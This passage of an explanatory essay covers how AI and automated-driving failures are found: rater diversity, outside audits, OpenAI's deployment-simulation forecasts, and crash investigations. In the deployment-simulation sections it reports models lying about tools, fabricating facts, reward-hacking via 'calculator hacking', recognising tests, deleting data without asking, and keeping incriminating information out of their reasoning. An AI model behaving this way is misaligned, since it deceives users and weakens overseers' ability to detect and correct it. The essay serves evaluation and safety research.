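Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which is harder to dismiss. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using solvers that search for the highest of 2,000 points. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.8 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for groups of the nine best individual solvers, and the random group scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Thompson had also reproduced the result but attributed it to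 randomness, because groups chosen to be as different as possible did worse than the typical random group. Grim and colleagues reply that other ways of choosing a diverse group regularly beat random selection.

Grim and colleagues object that the heights in the simulation were random, so the "best" solvers on one problem were lucky rather than expert, and were no more likely than others to do well on the next. When they gave neighbouring points similar heights, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of experts typically beat diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

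For testing, the useful part of the theorem is that copies of the same tester add nothing, as the example of the five local testers also shows. The theorem requires that somebody can always improve the answer, which in testing would mean that for every fault, somebody in the pool of testers can notice it. Developers worried about blind spots can't assume this, because they don't know which faults exist.

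### A field experiment with 400 engineers

Developers could also prevent some blind spots if a mixed team built better models in the first place. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether engineers' backgrounds affect the bias in their models. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups:

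- The first group got training data from an unrepresentative sample of people.
- The second got data without this problem.
- The third got the unrepresentative data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for such samples.

Each program then predicted scores for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also tested for discrimination by giving the programs pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

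Most of the bias came from the training data. Better data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder when they had better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most engineers given the paper didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

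The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased programs. This is weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers, who together made up only about 5% of the sample, or some 20 people.

However, errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. Two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman, so averaging predictions from a man and a woman gave better results. If two sets of errors are equally large, average zero and have a correlation of ρ, averaging the predictions multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2. This halves the error when the two sets are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 20% when ρ is 0.6.

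Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If unrepresentative data lead both engineers to underestimate the same group by ten points, their average will also be ten points too low. Cowgill and colleagues combined the predictions after the engineers had worked separately, so the experiment can't show whether a mixed team working together would have noticed the problem in the data. The experiment does suggest that a team with a limited budget should pay for representative data before relying on its own diversity to prevent a blind spot.

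### Whose judgement counts as a failure

Testers' backgrounds can also affect what they consider a failure. Developers often ask several people to rate an output and then keep only the average or the majority view. Suppose one rater in ten recognises a particular insult. A random panel of five will include at least one such rater 41% of the time, but such raters will form a majority less than 1% of the time, so the majority view will almost never reflect the insult.

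*DICES Dataset* (2023) avoids this loss. Many people rated each of its conversations with AI systems for safety, and the dataset keeps the full distribution of ratings along with each rater's ethnicity, age and gender.

In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues did something similar for AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from 30 groups, each defined by a combination of gender, age and ethnicity, such as young Black women. People from 20 to 30 of these groups saw each of 1,000 images with the prompt that had produced it, and rated how harmful it was to themselves and to others.

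The differences between broad groups were real but small. When asked about harm to themselves, women gave higher ratings than men with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Black raters gave higher ratings than white raters with a probability of 0.57. Age made almost no difference.

Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the first panel usually rated unsafe and the second usually rated safe. Panels of South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 such images out of the 450 that involved bias, or about 5% to 6%. These shares don't apply to live use, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

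The usual safety checks (two automated classifiers and raters trained in a written safety policy) also missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. The trained raters did better on violent and sexually explicit images, which take less cultural knowledge to recognise. Their backgrounds are unknown, so the gap between them and the diverse raters could come from their training, their demographics or both.

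A rater who gives a picture a higher harm rating may have noticed something that others missed, or may simply accept less offence than they do. One of the prompts was "muslim drinking", and a rater who knows that Islam forbids alcohol may see an insult where another sees only a man with a glass. Only differences in what raters notice support the claim that diverse teams find more failures. If raters understand a picture equally well but disagree about how much offence is acceptable, the developers have to decide whose standard to apply.

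The traits that matter vary by task. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a set of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, in which the raters' most significant traits were religious leaning, age and sexuality. A team that recruited testers only by gender and ethnicity would have missed all three.

People in the same profession can also disagree consistently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) compared three experts' ratings of AI answers about mental health. One expert gave 332 of 360 answers a score of 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. The stricter expert's ratings were consistent with their comments, which emphasised cultural context and engagement with the patient. A developer who hired only one of these experts would have received consistent ratings and no sign that another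 expert would disagree.

Language models may not be able to replace the missing people. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small model to rate the images as a member of each demographic group would. The correlation between its ratings and the real group's was about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was poor, though much better than the 0.02 without demographic information. A larger model might do better.

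### What practitioners report

Much of the evidence on how companies handle these problems comes from interviews. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 about the help commercial teams needed to build fairer products. They found that the solutions researchers were proposing matched those needs in some areas but not in others.

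One way to learn of failures that a team can't see for itself is *user-engaged auditing*, in which a company asks users to look for harmful behaviour. Deng and Holstein (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed practitioners who already did this and worked with them on ways to improve it. The practitioners had three main difficulties, which would look something like this for the pharmacy chatbot:

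- **Recruiting and motivating the right users.** The company doesn't know that foreign brand names are the problem, so it has no obvious reason to look for people who use them.
- **Guiding the audit.** Users who get no instructions may only ask about headaches, while users with a detailed list of questions will mostly find what the developers already suspected.
- **Acting on the reports.** "It gave my mother strange advice" doesn't tell an engineer which question, which medicine or which version of the chatbot was involved.

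Deng and Holstein also found obstacles inside the companies, so a diverse panel of users can notice a blind spot that the developers never fix.

*Team cards* are meant to make developers examine their own backgrounds. *Introducing the Team Card* (Modise, Avanaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that teams building medical AI record who their members are, how their training and experience might affect their decisions, and what they have done about it. A card for the speech-to-text service might show that nobody on the team speaks with the accent the service mishears.

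Modise and colleagues tried the idea on their own team, which was socially diverse. They report that this diversity did not automatically produce different ways of thinking, and that doing so took deliberate discussion. They still argue that diverse teams are better at finding blind spots, citing studies of business, science and medicine. They present the card as a way to collect the data needed to test whether diversity reduces bias in medical AI, so the card's own benefit is still unproven.

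### Small average effects on team performance

Research on teams in general gives less reason for optimism. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, found by searching in 13 languages. The average correlation with performance was 0.014 for demographic diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity (mostly the level and subject of people's education) and 0.042 for job-related diversity (mostly people's role and how long they had held it).

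All three correlations are positive but far below 0.1, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest correlation that would matter. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.042 means about 51% of teams with above-average diversity perform above average.

Some of the results cover teams and tasks that more closely resemble testing. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for other teams. It was 0.056 when the outcome was creativity or innovation. Cognitive and job-related diversity also had a more positive effect when tasks were complex, but demographic diversity did not. These differences are in the direction that supporters of mixed testing teams would expect, but the correlations are still small.

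The underlying correlations also vary widely around the averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of them lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity probably helps noticeably in some settings and does harm in others.

These results may not apply to finding failures, for two reasons. First, nearly half of the studies concerned management teams, whose performance depends on much more than noticing problems. Second, diverse teams may lose some of their advantage through conflict and poor communication. Testers can avoid much of this by working separately and then pooling their lists, as the evaluators in many usability studies do. One tester's unusual finding then stays on the list even if the others would have talked her out of it.

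Neither reason shows that diverse testers find more failures. To test that, researchers would need to give mixed and uniform teams of equal size and skill the same system and count the real failures each team finds, which none of the studies above did.

### Matching testers to failures

Most of the evidence for demographic diversity concerns blind spots, mainly offensive or biased content. People from different groups flag different images, and some of those differences probably reflect knowledge that others lack. There is little reason to expect a tester's age or ethnicity to help with a corner case such as a rare drug name combined with an alarm.

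Experience as a user is probably more useful for finding blind spots. A person who speaks with the accent will encounter the speech service's fault within minutes, whatever her age or gender. Demographic categories are a rough substitute for this experience, since many people of the same ethnicity don't have the accent. Developers should recruit people with the relevant experience when they can identify it. When they can't, recruiting across broad demographic groups at least improves the chance that someone on the team has it.

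Ordinary users seldom run into a corner case, but a specialist may be able to predict one. A pharmacist already knows that "clobazam" and "clonazepam" are easy to confuse, and a nurse knows which alarms sound while doctors are giving orders. Developers need both specialists to think of the case where an alarm sounds as a doctor orders one of these drugs. This is a good argument for disciplinary diversity, though nobody has tested it directly.

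The closest evidence comes from the banking system in Nielsen and Landauer's data. The probability of finding an average problem was 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that type of interface. By the formula, two people with both kinds of expertise would find 82% of the problems, and five people with neither would find 69%. This comparison supports adding relevant knowledge to a team, but not adding variety alone. It also concerns problems that were common enough for a small group to find.

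## Audits of deployed systems and forecasts checked against live use

If nobody on a team has the experience to notice a blind spot, it may go undetected until after launch, when outsiders can measure it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Raji and Buolamwini later retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

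| Product | Everyone, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |

A customer who knew only IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% could not have known that the product misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. All three companies had reduced their error rates for this group by the retest. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This contrast suggests that the first audit prompted the improvements, but both audits used the same photographs, so the products may have improved less on other faces.

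Koenecke and colleagues audited speech recognition products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They tested the products on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five products made more errors for Black speakers. The researchers measured each product once, so their study can't show whether the gap has closed since.

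A product can also do worse for patients in general than its maker reports. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The study covers a single hospital system, but any hospital with its own records could repeat it.

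### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Audits like these find common failures only after the public has been exposed to them. A company that already has an earlier version of a product in use can try to find them sooner, by running the new version on inputs that the old one received. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT, and calls the method *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published the details in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

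1. **Sample real conversations.** The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing information that identifies the user. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. **Generate a new reply.** The unreleased model answers that message, in conditions as close as possible to live use. If somebody had asked the old model for a recipe and then for the number of calories, the new model would see the old recipe and answer the question about calories.
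3. **Look for new kinds of misbehaviour.** An automated audit searches the new replies for problems that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Count the known kinds.** For each kind, the developers fix the instructions for a grader, which is itself a language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Recheck after release.** The developers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

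The fifth step is unusual. Few of the methods described so far produce a number that a developer can later find to be wrong.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live results.

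### How good the forecasts were

Three models and 20 behaviours gave 60 pairs of forecast and live rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times.

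The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed its uncertainty in 247 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5. Any forecast that gets this order roughly right will have a high correlation, including one that just repeats the rates of the old model, GPT-5.2. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the repeated GPT-5.2 rates.

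Before a launch, developers mostly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses difficult messages from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved and covers only disallowed content. Over three launches, the live rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

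Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. The simulation's advantage therefore comes partly from tests that had become too easy, which is a weakness of fixed test sets. Including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

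The simulation also avoids a problem with most other tests of language models, where a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests. It usually recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

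### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest alternative to a simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This takes no extra work, and overall the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
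| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that cases of fabricated facts would fall by half, but they increased.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases they later observed. The simulation scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so there was no evidence that the simulation was better overall. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The two largest differences, the simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts, almost cancelled out.

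The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The result for large changes is encouraging because those matter most to a developer. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because their rates changed, and nobody knows before launch which behaviours will change.

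The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI describes this as a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to do something that earns a good score in training but isn't what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 700,000 replies, that is 246 cases instead of 12. A forecast that repeated the old rate of 11.0 would also have been too low, but only by a factor of about three.

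The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The only forecasts for GPT-5.4 that Williams and colleagues made entirely before its release, registered on 6 March 2026, did not significantly beat either unchanged rates (p = 0.64) or estimates based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the live results, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which clearly beat the estimates from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). They then found two mistakes in the figures for the alternatives, and correcting these reduced the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047). They write that this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

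### Simulated surroundings and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people's conversations change once the new model is out. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

- They compared the result with GPT-5.4's live rate. The model and the mix of conversations are the same in both, so any difference comes from the simulated surroundings, such as a web search that returns something different.
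- They compared it with the result of running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the simulated surroundings are the same, so any difference comes from the conversations. These can change because users ask for other things, or because the model's earlier replies in the same conversation are different.

The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If the surroundings halved the measured rate of a behaviour and the old conversations doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right, but only by luck.

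The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulated surroundings. If the simulation had reproduced the surroundings perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed that software. This is good news for the method because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users ask.

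The error from changed conversations was smaller, but it may not stay that way. The four models were released within about seven months and did much the same things. A model with a new ability, such as managing a user's bank account, would get requests that don't appear in any old conversation.

The mix of conversations also shifts while a model is in use. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to the model's instructions. Even so, Williams and colleagues think they should probably have used only the most recent conversations rather than those from a long period.

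Surroundings are hardest to simulate for an *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

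To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

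### Which failures the method can find

Deployment simulation is mainly a way to find blind spots, because it replays ordinary requests in roughly the proportions in which they occur. If the pharmacy chain replaced its chatbot, a random sample of old questions would include foreign brand names even if nobody on the team had thought of them. No other method described so far turns up such cases with so little effort. But the chain can use it only for a replacement, since a first chatbot has no old conversations to replay.

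Sampling mostly misses rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a form of importance sampling. Extreme-value forecasting is another possibility, but it too depends on the kinds of query in the sample.

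Some common uses are missing too. The researchers replayed only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that reaches the model through other companies' software. The replay would therefore miss a blind spot that mainly affects scanned documents, or one in a pharmacy's chatbot built on OpenAI's model.

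The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses any case where a user pushes back on a bad answer and the new model then makes things worse. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this limitation may matter less than it seems.

The grader is probably the biggest weakness in finding blind spots, because it can count only the failures it detects. Checking the forecast after release doesn't solve this, because the same grader scores the live conversations. If it misses nine in ten failures both before and after launch, the forecast will look accurate even though the true failure rate is ten times the measured rate.

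The 20 behaviours also leave out ordinary mistakes. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is not true. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose and its reasoning treats the dose as correct, none of the 20 categories clearly covers the error. The pharmacy would need another grader that checks doses against a reliable source and recognises the foreign brand names.

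Williams and colleagues report one rate for each behaviour across all users. *Gender Shades* showed how much an overall rate can hide. Developers could split the replayed conversations by language or topic and compute a rate for each, but the published results don't include these rates.

The third step, the search for unlisted problems, has had little testing. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. They already knew about the behaviour when they checked, and it was fairly common, so they call this limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 live conversations found no new misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that it should have caught any that occurs in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 20 times in the sample. This assumes that the audit never misses a problem that appears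 ten or more times, which nobody has verified.

### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not a sound basis for choosing between two similar models.

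Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, long before any model showed calculator hacking, but they still revealed this behaviour in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one.

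Forecast errors for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and contain little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error across forms of misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can hardly detect concealed uncertainty from a confident answer alone.

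Because WildChat is public, researchers can also use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and their ranking was almost identical on both tests.

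Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that everyday conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. They also worry that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so its agreement does little to rule out that bias.

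None of these tests was independent. Williams, Sheahan and Carroll all work on the method at OpenAI, and only OpenAI has the live rates needed to check a forecast for ChatGPT. Researchers elsewhere can run the WildChat version on any model they can access, but they need help from the model's developer to check whether the results match real use.

### Use in system cards

OpenAI now includes deployment simulation in its system cards. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the company called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. It also suspected that removing personal information from the conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts.

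By July, OpenAI had changed how it reports the results. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it simulated the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 on the same kind of conversations and compared the two. If the simulated surroundings distort both rates equally, the distortion cancels out. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and didn't correct for testing many behaviours, so some of the reported changes may be false alarms.

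The surroundings had also become more realistic. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures test only the simulator. OpenAI did not take the most important step, comparing the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April with what happened, because it had changed its software so much that a fair comparison was no longer feasible.

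A forecast for coding agents was partly checked against live use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its own employees' use of the model. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting public use. The simulated tasks were also less convincing than in the earlier study. A model asked to pick the real task chose the simulated one 42% of the time.

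OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's graders relied on that reasoning to recognise misbehaviour in the earlier Codex simulations. If they still do, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

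## Incidents that testing missed

Developers can replay old conversations to estimate how often a model will misbehave. Accident investigators start from a single failure and work back to its causes, and sometimes to the tests that missed it.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The human operator in the car was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's behaviour in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

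| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
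| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

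By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her without braking harder than Uber allowed the software to. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before responding to such emergencies, to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After the delay, the software began to slow the car only gently, because its designers allowed maximum braking to prevent a collision but not to soften one. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

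Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the car was driving itself, although the NTSB writes "occasionally" in its analysis. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode involved hitting a pedestrian. The rule of three puts the rate of such collisions below about one in 17,000 runs. That bound applies only to the car and its operator together, because an attentive operator will brake for a jaywalker before anyone learns whether the software would have done so. Uber had trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but had not designed the software to account for them.

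The death involved both a blind spot and a corner case. The software was badly prepared for jaywalkers, who are common in cities. The collision also required repeated misclassification and a distracted operator within the same few seconds, a much rarer combination. The blind spot would have taken little effort to find. Applying the guide word "other than" to "pedestrian at a crosswalk" gives pedestrians anywhere else. The developers could then have looked up jaywalkers in their recordings and compared each predicted path with the real one.

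### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

This is the clearest corner case of the five. It requires a second driver to hit somebody first, and the victim to land in front of the driverless car and end up under it. Ordinary test driving would almost never produce that sequence. Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible, so a test of the car's behaviour after collisions could easily have scored the manoeuvre that harmed her as correct.

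A team could have found the fault without foreseeing the first collision. Using STPA, a method that looks for instructions that are unsafe in some circumstances, they could have asked when it would be dangerous for the car to start moving after a crash. One answer is when someone is under it, regardless of how the person got there.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars' software already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated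 20 August changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

The situation was common. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Waymo did not say in the recall report how it had tested the August release. Whatever the tests were, they did not stop a fault in an everyday situation from reaching the public, so this was a blind spot.

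Replay would have suited this failure because a stopped bus hardly reacts to the car. Waymo could have run the new software on recorded encounters with stopped buses and checked whether the car stayed still until the bus withdrew its stop arm. If the fault appeared in one encounter in 1,000, about 3,000 recordings would have given a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and a software fix reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

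On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. A complete fix should have brought the number close to zero. The larger number after the fix doesn't by itself show that the cars got worse, since that period was much longer and more people were watching for violations. Koopman had already argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem. Waymo replied to the inquiry that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times.

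### A wrong answer from a person

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

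A test of the driving software alone could have counted the stop as a success. The failure came from the software and the assistant together, so STPA suits this case too. Waymo could also test the assistants directly by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their live work and counting the mistakes.

This incident is best classed as a mixture for now. Stopped school buses are common, but nobody has published how often the cars request help with one or how often the assistants answer wrongly. The incident was a corner case if this assistant made a rare mistake, but Waymo has a second blind spot if assistants often misjudge the signals, for instance because the video is unclear.

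### OpenAI's flattering update

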